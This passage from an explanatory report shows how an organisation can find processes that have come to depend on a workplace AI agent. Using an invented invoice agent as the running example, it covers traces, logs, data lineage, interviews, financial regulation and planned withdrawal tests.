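Even without prompts, a log can invade people's privacy, because it shows when each clerk was working and how often they asked for help. The owner in the invented example could record all six team members as "accounts payable", since he or she is looking for callers outside the team. If the security department needs individual names, it can keep them in a separate log that fewer people can open.

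### From traces to a dependency graph

*Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (Krasnovsky, 2025) gives an exact rule for turning traces into a graph. Each span that has a parent adds an arrow from the parent's system to the span's system, and duplicate arrows are then removed. In the invented trace, this produces one arrow from the payment scheduler to the invoice agent and one from the invoice agent to the purchase-order system. Spans 2 and 3 are both inside the invoice agent, so they add no arrow between systems.

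The rule needs a correction when a system sends results without a request. Krasnovsky draws an arrow from the sender of a message to its receiver, but in this case the receiver uses the output. If the invoice agent sent each new flag to a dashboard, the rule would produce an arrow from the agent to the dashboard. A dependency graph needs that arrow reversed, or a search for the agent's consumers will miss the dashboard.

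Suppose the owner of the invented agent joins the traces from several months and finds these paths:

- borrowing plan → weekly cash forecast → payment scheduler → invoice agent
- contract renewals → supplier-rating program → invoice agent
- stock reordering → supplier-rating program → invoice agent
- stock reordering → purchasing agent → invoice agent
- finance dashboard → invoice agent
- log-copying script → invoice agent

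To count the processes that a failure could affect, the owner starts at the invoice agent and follows the arrows backwards. Five outside callers use the agent directly. Four more processes use it through an intermediary: the cash forecast, the borrowing plan, contract renewals and stock reordering. Each process counts once, even stock reordering, which has two routes to the agent. A failure could therefore affect nine processes outside the team.

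It might affect fewer. The path from contract renewals combines arrows from separate traces, since the rating program collects flags on one day and the renewals process reads the ratings on another. Renewals might use only ratings based on delivery times, and then the invoice agent would not affect them.

Krasnovsky tested the accuracy of a graph of this kind on a demonstration web shop made up of many small services. Krasnovsky used the graph to predict what share of customer requests would succeed if some of the services failed, then shut down random services and measured the actual share. With about 10 per cent of the services down, the predicted success rate was 78 per cent and the actual rate was 68 per cent. With about 90 per cent down, the predicted rate was 5 per cent and the actual rate was 17 per cent. The predictions followed the overall decline, but could be too high or too low.

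The shop also had arrows that didn't affect the customer. Its checkout service sent messages to accounting and fraud-detection services, but a customer could get a response without either. Ignoring these arrows changed the predictions by at most about 0.001 percentage points. The arrow to accounting would still matter to an owner interested in the accounts, because the accounting service needs those messages.

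### Comparing the graph with the register

The invented graph contains three callers that are missing from the register: the payment scheduler, the supplier-rating program and the log-copying script. A consumer can also appear in the register but not in the graph, perhaps because it has stopped using the agent, runs too rarely to show up, or reads a file instead of making calls. A caller that appears in both may still be using the agent for something the owner never agreed to.

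To investigate an unknown caller, the owner can look up who requested its key, which machine it runs on and when it is active. Calls at six every Tuesday and Friday morning probably come from a scheduled job. The owner should then ask the people responsible what the job does with the agent's answer and what happens if no answer arrives. The owner records their reply in the register, along with the name of someone to warn before the agent changes.

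### Indicators of growing dependence

Tracking a few numbers makes growth easier to notice between reviews. In the table, C is the number of outside callers and U is how many of them are undeclared. N is the number of calls a week and Nₒ is how many come from outside the team. I is the number of indirect consumers, meaning processes that reach the agent only through an intermediary. The month 6 figures are also invented.

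| Indicator (invented example) | Formula | Month 6 | Month 9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callers outside the owning team | C | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Share of calls from outside | Nₒ ÷ N | 180 ÷ 900 = 20% | 420 ÷ 1,200 = 35% | +15 percentage points |
| Share of outside callers undeclared | U ÷ C | 1 ÷ 3 = 33% | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% | +27 percentage points |
| Indirect consumers | I | 1 | 4 | +3 |

For large counts, the owner can calculate growth as (new − old) ÷ old. Outside calls grew by (420 − 180) ÷ 180, or 133 per cent, while calls from the team went from 720 to 780, a rise of 8 per cent. Percentages are less useful for small counts. An increase from three callers to five is 67 per cent, but "two more" is clearer.

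Each indicator can change for reasons that have nothing to do with dependence. The share of calls from outside the team would fall if the team used the agent more. The owner could bring the undeclared share to zero by adding three names to the register. The number of indirect consumers may jump after engineers repair a gap in the traces, even if those consumers have been there for months. It helps to note such repairs beside the figures.

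### Why call volume does not measure importance

Call counts are easy to obtain but can be a poor way to rank consumers. In the invented example, ranking by call count would give almost the reverse of a useful order.

| Outside caller (invented example) | Declared? | Calls a week | Indirect consumers behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-copying script | No | 240 | 0 |
| Finance dashboard | Yes | 90 | 0 |
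| Purchasing agent | Yes | 60 | 1 |
| Supplier-rating program | No | 28 | 2 |
| Payment scheduler | No | 2 | 2 |

The script makes more than half of the outside calls, and nobody reads the log it writes. The payment scheduler makes less than half a per cent of them, two a week, with one before each payment run. It uses the agent's list to hold back disputed invoices. Without the list, the company would either pay those invoices or pay nobody.

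Call counts mostly reflect how engineers wrote the calling program. One program might ask about 500 invoices in a single call, while another makes a separate call for each. A program that stores the agent's answers calls less often than one that doesn't, but may need them just as much. A program that repeats failed requests makes more calls on days when the agent is working badly.

Volume is still useful for estimating costs and noticing changes. If the rating program's calls dropped from 28 to none, somebody should find out why. But the payment scheduler, probably the most important new consumer, made only two of the 240 outside calls a week added since month 6.

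### How long to watch

A job that runs on the last day of each month can go 31 days between runs, for example from 31 July to 31 August, so a 30-day window could miss it. Quarterly runs can be 92 days apart, so a 90-day window can miss one, as it did with the agent's contract check. If a quarterly job runs on schedule, a 100-day window will include at least one run and a 190-day window will include at least two. Seeing two runs helps to distinguish a regular job from a single experiment.

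Short windows can also miss ordinary connections. Krasnovsky built the shop's graph many times from traces collected over a short period. The graph always had 16 services, but the number of arrows varied between 22 and 30. Krasnovsky doesn't explain the variation, but some calls may not have happened during collection.

The owner should count callers over the whole window but report call volumes per week. The logs would have to go back about 13 months to catch yearly jobs. The invented agent hasn't existed that long, so its owner has to ask colleagues about those jobs. Keeping logs that long is easier to justify if the entries are short and contain no prompts.

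### What defeats the method

**Shared accounts.** If three programs use one login, the log shows a single caller. The five outside callers in the invented example are therefore a minimum, and Baron's survey suggests that shared accounts are common. A login that is active on several machines at once may be shared. If an analyst's personal agent uses the analyst's own login, the log doesn't distinguish the agent's requests from the analyst's.

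**Broken identifiers.** When one program puts a task in a queue, the program that picks it up may not receive the request's identifier. The work still gets done, but the trace breaks, and later calls look like the start of a new request. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,133 services at a major short-video platform and classified 673 of them (59 per cent) as having at least one such break.

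If each caller has its own key, a break in a trace usually hides only the processes behind the direct caller, so the count of indirect consumers is too low.

Some calls without a parent are independent work rather than breaks in a trace. Dang and colleagues inspected 1,088 calls without a parent. In 53.3 per cent of cases, either no user request had caused the call or engineers had deliberately separated the work, as they might for a nightly clean-up. Only 15.6 per cent were parts of a request that had lost its identifier. Most of the rest came from mismatched settings or from helper programs with no identity of their own. To tell breaks from independent work, the researchers sent test traffic to a service and compared its calls with those it made while idle. Calls that appeared only with the traffic belonged to a request.

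In 20 cases that engineers repaired by hand, the median repair took 90 minutes, not counting review and release. Dang and colleagues built an AI system to make these repairs, and over 112 days the rate of breaks needing repair fell from 20.1 to 8.6 per cent. So even a company with a dedicated repair system should expect some missing arrows. A smaller organisation has fewer connections to repair, but probably also less tracing.

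**Sampled traces.** Many systems keep only a fraction of their traces to save storage, so the traces often miss consumers that call rarely, which are the ones an owner most needs to find. Suppose the invented company keeps 1 per cent of traces, chosen at random. The payment scheduler makes 26 calls over 13 weeks, and the chance that at least one is kept is 1 − 0.99²⁶, or about 23 per cent. The log-copying script makes 3,120 calls in the same period and is virtually certain to appear. A quarterly job that makes a single call has a 1 per cent chance of appearing.

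Sampling can also break a trace into pieces if each system decides separately what to keep. *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (2021) suggests that systems pass on the identifier of the last span kept, so the pieces can be joined later. A simpler precaution for a single agent is to write one short log entry for every call and sample only the detailed traces.

**Agents in chat channels.** An ordinary trace of the Slack exchange between Anthropic's two agents would show that the incident-response agent had used its Slack tool and, separately, that the coding agent had started work. Nothing would link the two events unless the message carried a request identifier. Anthropic's staff reconstructed the exchange by reading the logs, but this would soon become impractical where agents routinely message each other. One remedy is for both agents to log the chat service's identifier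 for the message, so that the two records can be linked.

### Agents that nobody has registered

An unregistered agent on somebody's laptop may call the invoice agent under that person's login. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports a November 2026 test of Agent Detector, a program that looks for such agents on Windows computers.

The program checks which software is connected to a known AI model service and whether that software also runs commands on the computer. It also looks at settings, installed products and traces of recent use. Ordinary software may also hold a connection open and run commands, so behaviour alone isn't enough to identify an agent. The researchers use the term "behavioural twin" for software that does everything an agent does but connects to a service that isn't AI.

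They wrote 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads, including three behavioural twins, and ran them all five times with an ordinary user's access and five times with an administrator's. They counted a program as detected if the detector flagged it in most of the five runs. For comparison, they tried two rules based only on behaviour, which gave the same results at both levels of access.

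| Method | Agents found, out of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Detector, ordinary user | 12 | 0 |
| Agent Detector, administrator | 11 | 0 |
| Behaviour only, certain types of program | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour only, any program | 10 | 4 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. This is good evidence that a detector needs information about which service a program is connecting to. The test is too small to give a reliable error rate. A perfect score on 12 agents is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74 per cent, and with only nine harmless workloads, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about a third. The researchers had also corrected the program after seeing it fail on some of the same cases, and they scanned within seconds of starting each agent, when detection is easiest.

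Detection depended heavily on timing. Some model services share their network addresses with unrelated websites, and the program can identify a connection to one of these services only while the name that was looked up remains in Windows' cache, which is between one and five minutes. When the researchers scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that connected only intermittently, they detected it 15 times. The program normally scans once an hour. If every scan had the same chance of success, eight scans would detect such an agent about 98 per cent of the time, but only if it kept working all day. They would usually miss an agent that ran for only 20 minutes that day.

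The program missed three further agents entirely. One reached its model through an unlisted intermediary whose address was written into the agent's code. Another ran for five seconds and finished before the scan. The last ran inside a Linux system on the same computer, where the Windows scan couldn't detect it. The test didn't cover agents that run in the cloud.

The detector is stricter about privacy than many logging tools because it never reads prompts or file contents. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice they must acknowledge rather than blocking the agent.

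To show that an agent found on a laptop uses the invoice agent, the owner has to match the laptop and its user with an entry in the invoice agent's log. If an analyst's login appears in the log at three in the morning, that analyst's laptop would be a sensible place to look for an agent.

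## Finding dependence that logs do not show

In the invented example, the month-end report will never appear in the invoice agent's log, however long the owner keeps the log. The agent does nothing more with its file after writing it, and the analyst's script opens the file from the shared folder without involving the agent.

The analyst was just as hard to find before writing the script, because nobody else knew that the analyst regularly copied the figures by hand. The graph the owner built from calls contains nine outside processes, but it omits both the report and the finance manager's cash plan, which draws on the report.

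### Where reading leaves a record

The system that stores the agent's output may keep its own record of who reads it.

| Where the agent writes | What may record a reader | What that record misses |
|---|---|---|
| A file in a shared folder | The file server's access log, if an administrator has turned it on | Anyone working from a copy |
| A database table | The database's audit log | The people behind a shared login, and the readers of any report built from the table |
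| A ticket, or a note in another system | That system's viewing history, if it has one | People who act on the notification email without opening the ticket |
| An email | The mail server's record of delivery | Whether anyone read the message or acted on it |

Suppose an administrator turns on access logging for the finance folder in the invented example. Over 90 days, a nightly backup would open the agent's file 90 times, and the month-end script would open it two or three times. Virus scanners and search tools also open files. The owner has to exclude the programs that open everything in the folder and look at what remains. The logging also has to cover at least one month-end, or it will miss the script.

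### How data lineage is collected

Data lineage is a record of where data came from, what changed it and where it went. A lineage graph includes files, tables and columns as well as programs, so it can connect the invoice agent to the month-end report through the file.

Some tools work out lineage by reading code. If a database query adds rows from a table of flagged invoices to a table of supplier ratings, the tool can draw an arrow between the two tables before the query runs. The tool may fail on a script that builds its input file's name while running.

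Other tools collect lineage as jobs run. The scheduler or database reports what each job read and wrote, and OpenLineage, an open standard, gives these reports a common format. They show what actually happened, but only on systems that someone has connected. The analyst's script runs on an office computer, so neither approach would find it unless the analyst registered the script.

Sculley and colleagues point out that compilers can work out which parts of a program use which others, but similar tools for data are far less common. They describe one system in which engineers annotate each data source and automated checks confirm that every dependency has its annotations. Engineers can then find every consumer of a data source before they move or delete it.

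The record should cover individual columns. In an example from the same paper, a company changes its product numbers and keeps both the old and new ones in its data. A model still relies on the old numbers for some products, which causes problems a year later when the database stops receiving them. Table-level lineage would show that the model used the table, but not that it needed the column of old numbers.

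### Labelling what the agent writes

An owner can make the agent's output easier to trace by labelling it at source. In the invented example, each row of the shared file could have five extra columns.

| Added column | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Written by | Invoice agent, version 2 |
| Run | A code that also appears in the agent's log |
| Time written | 30 September, 04:52 |
| Checked by a person | No |
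| Contact | The owner's email address |

The new columns should go on the right. The month-end script reads the amounts from the fourth column, so an owner who put the labels on the left would break the report.

In a database, the agent should write to its own columns and never overwrite those that people fill in. In tickets and emails, it should post from its own account and end with its name and a contact. The contact is probably the most useful part of the label, because an analyst about to build a script on the agent's output can see whom to tell. Learning about the script this way is far easier than finding it afterwards.

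Labels stay with the data as long as people and programs copy whole rows. The month-end script adds up the amounts but doesn't carry the labels over to the total. The analyst pastes the total into the report as a plain number, and the finance manager types it into a cash plan, where nothing shows that it came from the agent's work. Another agent that summarises the invoice agent's notes may leave out the contact line. If a clerk rewrites half of a note, the whole note is still labelled as the agent's work.

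Lineage software can carry a label through automated steps, but not when someone retypes the figure. The analyst could restore the label by adding one sentence under the total, saying that the figure comes from the invoice agent's file and that nobody has checked every row.

### The spreadsheet behind Health New Zealand's accounts

Health New Zealand, the national health service, relied on a single Excel file in which many figures were no longer linked to a source. Deloitte's *Health NZ Financial Management Review* (2024) examined why the organisation's finances deteriorated in the 2023/24 financial year. The Ministry of Health commissioned the review for itself, the Treasury and Health New Zealand.

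The organisation began in July 2022 as a merger of 28 bodies, including 20 district health boards. It had over 85,000 staff and spent about NZ$28 billion. Each district sent in its figures, and staff combined them in one spreadsheet. Deloitte found that this spreadsheet was the main file for managing the organisation's financial performance and the source of its monthly finance report, even though more suitable systems were available.

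The review lists five flaws in the file:

- Staff had often typed in fixed values, which were hard to trace and did not update when the source changed.
- Some errors, such as releasing the same accrual (an amount set aside for an expected cost) twice, came to light only in a later month.
- When districts changed their figures for earlier periods, the combined file did not pick up the changes.
- The weak link to source records made the figures easy to manipulate.
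- A slip such as a missing zero could easily get in.

Combining the figures usually took 12 to 15 days a month, and analysing them took another five. The board received each report about a month after the period ended, and the government bodies monitoring the organisation waited one to two months, sometimes longer.

In November 2023, the hospital division forecast that it would be NZ$978 million over budget by the end of the year. That same month, the board received the national report for October, which showed a surplus of NZ$12 million for the year so far. Deloitte doesn't blame the spreadsheet for that gap. It attributes the wider decline to many causes, including inaccurate budgets and ineffective savings plans, but mainly to the failure to notice and respond as spending outgrew revenue.

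The review was advisory work rather than an audit, and was based partly on interviews. It doesn't explain how the file became so important or whether anyone decided it should. The case is therefore good evidence of what can go wrong when a large organisation relies on figures it can't trace, but it provides little evidence about unplanned growth.

The comparison with agents also has limits. Health New Zealand's districts knew about the spreadsheet because they supplied its figures, but only the analyst knows about the month-end script. A spreadsheet changes only when somebody edits it or its source data changes, whereas an agent may start writing differently because a supplier has updated the model. An agent can also send messages and change records by itself. It may stop working when its supplier withdraws the model, unless the company runs the model on its own machines, while anyone with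 a copy of a spreadsheet can keep using it.

An agent's errors should be easier to trace than a spreadsheet's, because the agent's software can record every step it takes. The owner could trace a wrong amount in the file from the invented example back to the invoice it came from, while a number that someone typed into Excel a year ago may have no such record.

### Starting from a process that must not fail

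The organisation can also start with a process that must not fail, list every step and input, and ask what would happen without each one. This works even if nobody has kept logs.

In the invented example, someone could start with the finance manager's cash plan and work backwards.

| Step (invented example) | What it needs | If that is missing | If that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan next month's cash | The month-end report | The manager works from last month's figures | The company may keep too little cash |
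| Compile the month-end report | The total of disputed invoices | The report is late or incomplete | The manager probably doesn't notice |
| Add up the disputed invoices | Today's file in the shared folder | The script uses yesterday's file | The script adds up the wrong amounts |
| Write the file | The invoice agent | Nobody left in the team knows how to make the list | A clerk may catch the error, but the file keeps it |

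The exercise works best when the people who do the work go through what they did last month with the real files open. A manager describing the process from memory may leave out the script.

It's also easy to stop asking too soon. If the analyst says that the disputed total comes from the finance folder, the interviewer might write down "shared folder" and move on, but the folder only stores the file. The interviewer has to keep asking until they find the person or system that produces the data, which here is the invoice agent, at the fourth step.

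Mapping one process might take several people an afternoon, so an organisation can't map them all. It will map the ones somebody already considers important, and so miss agents behind processes whose importance nobody has noticed. A search that starts from the agent avoids this problem, which is a good reason to do both.

### What financial regulators require

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires banks, building societies, insurers, payment institutions and several other kinds of firm to map some of their services in this way. The FCA's *SYSC 15A.4 Mapping* requires them to document the people, processes, technology, facilities and information necessary for each important business service, in enough detail to find and fix weaknesses. They must review this work after any material change to the business, and at least once a year.

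The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) defines an important business service as one that a firm provides to clients and whose disruption could cause them intolerable harm or threaten the financial system. For each of these services, the firm sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption it could allow before such harm might follow. The tolerance must include a length of time and may include other measures. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to do the mapping and testing needed to stay within their tolerances.

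Suppose a bank uses an agent to sort customers' reports of stolen cards, and has set a tolerance of four hours for blocking a card. If staff would need six hours to sort the reports by hand, the bank can't stay within its tolerance without the agent. A time limit is less helpful if the agent keeps running but sorts the reports wrongly, so the bank might also set a limit on the number of cards it fails to block.

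The UK rule covers information as well as technology, so a file that an agent writes belongs on the map if an important service needs it. But if the map is reviewed only once a year, such a file can stay off it for months. The invented agent is nine months old, and the month-end script dates from month 5. If the last review took place just before the pilot began, the next could still be three months away.

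Even at a bank, the rule would probably not cover the invented agent, because an accounts-payable team pays the bank's own suppliers rather than serving its clients. The rule would apply if a client service came to depend on the agent's output.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to most EU financial firms since January 2025, covers more internal work. Article 8 requires a firm to document all the business functions that IT supports, the data and systems behind them, and their dependencies. These functions include accounts payable, so an EU bank would have to include the invoice agent. The firm must also document which processes depend on outside technology suppliers. That record would include the company that provides the agent's model, but not the analyst who reads the agent's file.

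Both sets of rules are broad enough to include agents, though neither was written for them. UK supervisors have begun to explain what they expect for AI, mostly through examples. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, collects examples of good and poor practice. *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that these examples are relevant to agentic AI and create no new requirements.

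National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes including dependencies on AI models in resilience planning as good practice. Some firms had built products around a single model with no alternative, and one had to redesign its product when the model was retired. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) says the regulator suggests low-risk pilots before full deployment. It predicts that the regulator will expect more of firms as their business comes to depend on AI. A firm can act on this only if it notices when a pilot is no longer low-risk.

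In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for companies that want to offer agentic products in financial services. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the regulator is mainly concerned with agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments, and it expects firms to consider the resilience of their own and their partners' platforms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* quotes the regulator as saying it will assess these services "including how they develop over time". That comes close to watching for unplanned growth, but it applies to services that firms provide, not to a tool that a finance team set up for itself.

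The Bank of England takes a similar position. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) describes the Bank's regulation as technology-agnostic and says that its Financial Policy Committee has asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. Under the FCA's *CTPS 4.7 Requirement 6*, a supplier that the Treasury designates as critical has 12 months to document its own resources and their interdependencies. Breeden wrote in April 2026 that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers.

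No regulator in the UK or the EU appears to have published a case against a firm for leaving an agent off its dependency map, but many firms have agents to map. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of the 105 firms that completed a full Bank of England and FCA survey had deployed agents. This figure describes only those firms, not the whole sector.

Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that only 2 per cent had deployed agents with broad autonomy, and that most agents made recommendations for people to act on. This limits what an agent can do by mistake, but people can still come to depend on it. If staff no longer know how to reach a decision without the recommendation, the work will stop whenever the agent is unavailable.

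### Questions that reveal dependence

Asking people about their work is better than asking whether they depend on the agent, because some won't know that they do. The analyst, for example, may think of the file as "the disputes list" and not know that an agent writes it.

| Question | The analyst's answer (invented example) | What the owner learns |
|---|---|---|
| What would be late tomorrow if the file didn't arrive tonight? | Nothing, unless it's the end of the month | When an outage would do harm |
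| Who last made this list by hand, and when? | A clerk who has changed jobs, more than six months ago | The fallback may no longer work |
| What did you stop doing when you started using the file? | Emailing accounts payable | What the old method was |
| How would you notice a wrong figure? | The total would look too high | Small errors would get through |
| What do you do if the file is late? | It never has been | Nobody has tried an alternative |
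| Who gets what you make from it? | The finance manager | Whom to interview next |

The first question needs to be asked about more than one date. If it were asked only about the 12th of the month, the analyst's honest answer would suggest no dependence at all.

The owner can start by interviewing people who used to ask the team for something and no longer do. Searching the team's old inbox for regular requests that stopped after the pilot began would give the owner a short list of names, including the analyst's.

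Some people will be reluctant to admit that they use a file without permission. The owner will get better answers by explaining that the interviews are meant to warn them before anything changes. Others may exaggerate their need because they want to keep the agent, or insist that they could easily do the work by hand when they haven't tried for months. Interviews also can't reveal a task that people don't know exists. The accountants at AccComp could not have told an interviewer about the depreciation entries their software had been making.

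### Indirect signs

Complaints after a small change are among the clearest signs of unplanned dependence. If the owner renames a column and someone in treasury asks two days later where it went, the owner has found someone who depends on it. Support staff tend to close these complaints once the problem is fixed, so the owner should ask them to pass on the person's name and what they were trying to do. A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence that nobody depends on the output, because a script can read the wrong column and finish normally, and someone who uses the file once a month may not notice a change for weeks.

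Support requests from strangers are useful for the same reason. Someone who asks when tonight's file will be ready is waiting for it. Sorting the agent's support messages by department takes a few minutes, and it is worth calling any department that isn't in the register.

Written procedures can also reveal a consumer. The owner should search shared documents for the agent's name and for the names of its file, folder and column headings, because a procedure might tell staff to take the disputed total from the finance folder without mentioning an agent. A reference in training material for new staff is a stronger sign of dependence, because people who learn the job from it may never learn another way to do it.

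Staffing decisions are harder to find and usually more serious. If a manager leaves a clerk's post empty because the agent now does the checking, going back to manual checking would mean hiring and training someone. The reason may appear only in a budget request, as a saving credited to automation. Posts go unfilled for many other reasons, so the owner has to ask the manager whether they expected the agent to keep running. If they did, they need to know that the agent is still a pilot and that its end date passed three months ago.

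## Testing dependence by withdrawing or changing the agent

The owner can use logs, maps and interviews to work out who probably depends on the agent, then check by withdrawing the agent briefly and seeing what stops. This may also reveal consumers that the other methods missed, because some of them will complain.

### Chubby's planned outages

The best-known test of this kind involves Chubby, a Google service that became too dependable. Programs on different machines use Chubby to agree which of them is in charge of a shared job. Google's engineers soon found other uses for it, the most popular of which was looking up where other programs were running. Chubby's designers had not foreseen this use, according to *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006).

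Developers tended to treat Chubby as though it were always available. Burrows describes a large system that spent tens of minutes recovering whenever Chubby switched to a new main server, even though the switch typically took about 14 seconds.

At first Google tried milder remedies than an outage. Engineers reviewed each team's plans for using Chubby and supplied software that shielded applications from short failures. But developers often couldn't predict how their use would grow. One team wrote a module that stored a little data about a small group's uploads in Chubby. Two other services adopted the module for many more users and eventually used more space than all of Chubby's other clients combined. Moving the data elsewhere took about a year.

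The global version of Chubby, whose copies run in widely separated places, rarely failed. It caused the most trouble because service owners built on it as if it never would. When it did fail, their services failed too, often in ways the public could see.

Google therefore began planned outages of global Chubby. According to its book on site reliability engineering, engineers take the service down on purpose if real failures during a quarter have not already pushed its availability below target. Suppose the target were 99.9 per cent, which allows about 130 minutes of downtime in a 90-day quarter. If real failures had used up 50 of those minutes, engineers would have about 80 left for a planned outage.

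The rule fits Google's wider policy, described in *Embracing Risk*, another chapter of the book, of treating an availability target as both a maximum and a minimum. Chubby's users therefore lose nothing that Google promised them.

The book reports that the outages expose unreasonable dependencies soon after engineers add them, but it doesn't give the number of dependencies exposed. The case is good evidence that a large company can run such tests routinely, but weaker evidence of how many dependencies the tests expose. A pilot agent usually has no availability target to trigger an outage automatically, so its owner has to choose a date for one.

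### A procedure for an agent

For the invented invoice agent, a withdrawal test could go like this:

1. **List the known consumers.** The owner has found five outside callers, the month-end report and several processes behind them. Anyone else who turns up is new.
2. **Set stopping conditions.** The owner writes down what would end the test early, such as a payment run due within the hour and no list of disputed invoices. Someone other than the owner can also call a halt.
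3. **Confirm the fallback.** A week before the test, a clerk makes the list by hand and notes how long it takes.
4. **Warn people.** The owner writes to the known consumers and puts a notice in the file's contact column for everyone else.
5. **Withdraw a little.** The first test lasts an hour or affects one caller.
6. **Record what fails.** The record includes when each failure happened and how anyone noticed it.
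7. **Restore the agent.** The owner checks that it works and deals with the requests that piled up.
8. **Follow up each surprise.** The owner finds out who runs the program that failed, asks what it was for, and adds it to the register.

The third step may make the rest unnecessary. If no clerk can make the list, the owner has already found the most serious problem, and an outage would only add harm.

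Stopping conditions matter because even experienced engineers are sometimes surprised. Google also breaks many of its other systems on purpose to test them. Google's *Emergency Response* reports that most of these tests go roughly as expected, and that engineers find some weaknesses and hidden dependencies.

The owner has to withdraw the agent's output as well as the agent. The month-end script will use yesterday's file unless the owner moves it out of the shared folder for the length of the test. A program that calls the agent and stores its answers may also keep working until those answers expire.

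Engineers often limit the damage by disturbing only part of the traffic. O'Reilly's *Chaos Engineering*, a book on testing systems by causing failures in them, describes experiments on a small fraction of live requests. This works well for a service with millions of requests, but less well for an agent with important callers that use it rarely. Suppose the owner refuses 10 per cent of the invented agent's calls at random for a week. The payment scheduler makes two calls that week, so the chance that at least one is refused is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. The log-copying script makes 240 calls and is almost certain to have one refused. The month-end script makes no calls, so the test can't affect it. Withdrawing the agent from one caller at a time is slower but doesn't favour the busiest callers.

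### Milder and stronger versions

The owner can also slow the agent down, refuse only undeclared callers, or rehearse an outage on paper.

| Version | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who could suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full withdrawal of agent and file | Anything that needs the agent during the test | Jobs that aren't due, and people who simply wait | Every consumer |
| Added delay | Programs with time limits, and people waiting for an answer | Anything that can wait longer than the delay | Consumers with tight deadlines |
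| Refusal of undeclared callers | Who is behind an unknown login | File readers, and callers hidden behind a declared login | People the owner couldn't warn |
| Rehearsal on paper | Missing skills, names and instructions | Anything nobody in the room knows about | Nobody |

A delay has to be long to have any effect. Google's engineers once slowed some Chubby requests to discourage wasteful use, and Burrows reports that developers noticed only when the delays lasted more than ten seconds and kept recurring. In the invented example, a ten-second delay would annoy a clerk, but only a delay of about an hour would affect the month-end script.

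In the invented example, refusing undeclared callers would cut off the payment scheduler, which may be the agent's most important outside caller, and leave the finance dashboard running. The owner should use this version only when all other attempts to identify a caller have failed, and never on a payment morning.

A rehearsal on paper is the easiest test and a sensible place to start. The agent's consumers meet, and someone announces that the agent stopped an hour ago. With the real files open, each person explains what they would do next. Like an interview, though, a rehearsal would have missed AccComp's depreciation entries.

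### The chance of catching a rare job

An outage reveals a scheduled job's dependence on the agent only if the job is due to run during the outage. If a job runs once every T days, a one-day outage on a random day has a 1/T chance of coinciding with a run. With n independent one-day outages, the chance that at least one coincides with a run is 1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ.

| How often the job runs | One random day | Ten random days |
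|---|---|---|
| Twice a week | 29% | 97% |
| Once a week | 14% | 79% |
| Once in 30 days | 3% | 29% |
| Once in 91 days | 1% | 10% |
| Once a year | 0.3% | 3% |

The owner would need 89 random outages, more than any organisation would tolerate, to have a 95 per cent chance that at least one coincides with a job that runs once every 30 days.

Choosing outage dates from the calendar works far better. An outage on the last day of the month will coincide with every month-end job that runs on schedule. The owner doesn't need to know about any particular job, only that finance departments do certain things at month-end. The last day of a quarter covers quarterly jobs as well. The owner of the invented agent could also pick a Tuesday or Friday, when the payment scheduler runs.

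A test does the most harm on the dates when it finds the most dependence. Testing in a quiet hour does less harm but also finds less. Google used to close its advertising customers' website for regular maintenance, which was acceptable because most of them worked in business hours. An outage outside those hours would reveal little about what those customers needed during the day.

A short withdrawal on an important date is often the best compromise. If the analyst's script runs at 6:00, the owner can move the file it needs at 5:30 and put it back at 6:30. The script fails, the analyst reruns it at 7:00, and the report is an hour late.

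### What withdrawals of AI services have revealed

No published study appears to describe an organisation deliberately withdrawing a workplace agent to find out who depended on it. The closest evidence comes from a small chatbot experiment, outages and suppliers retiring their models.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to work without AI chatbots and similar tools for four working days. Participants kept a diary and gave an interview afterwards. Some put tasks off until the study ended or gave them up. Others accepted worse writing, and one had to rearrange work or stay late because finding materials took so much longer. None of this would produce an error message, so an owner who watched only for failed programs could conclude that nobody had needed the tool.

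One student said they would not have taken part if a coding assignment had fallen in the same week. A withdrawal test that relies on volunteers may therefore leave people out when they depend on the tool most. The diaries also can't show how often participants missed the tools, because Oh and colleagues asked for at least five entries a day and collected 200, exactly that minimum.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, studied unplanned outages. Wu compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at AI and computing providers, and compared disruptions at OpenAI and Anthropic with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when trading programs are released and when they trade. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67 per cent of its usual level, and two days later it was at 66 per cent. Programs already in use traded at their normal rate.

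The developers apparently depended on AI to write the programs, which ran without it. The blockchain doesn't record who uses AI, so Wu inferred the dependence from the timing. The inference is fairly strong, because the number of accounts releasing contracts of all kinds, most of them unrelated to trading, did not fall. Wu attributes the second dip to interruptions early in development, which delayed releases planned for a day or two later. In a withdrawal test, an owner who stopped recording when the agent came back would miss delayed effects like this.

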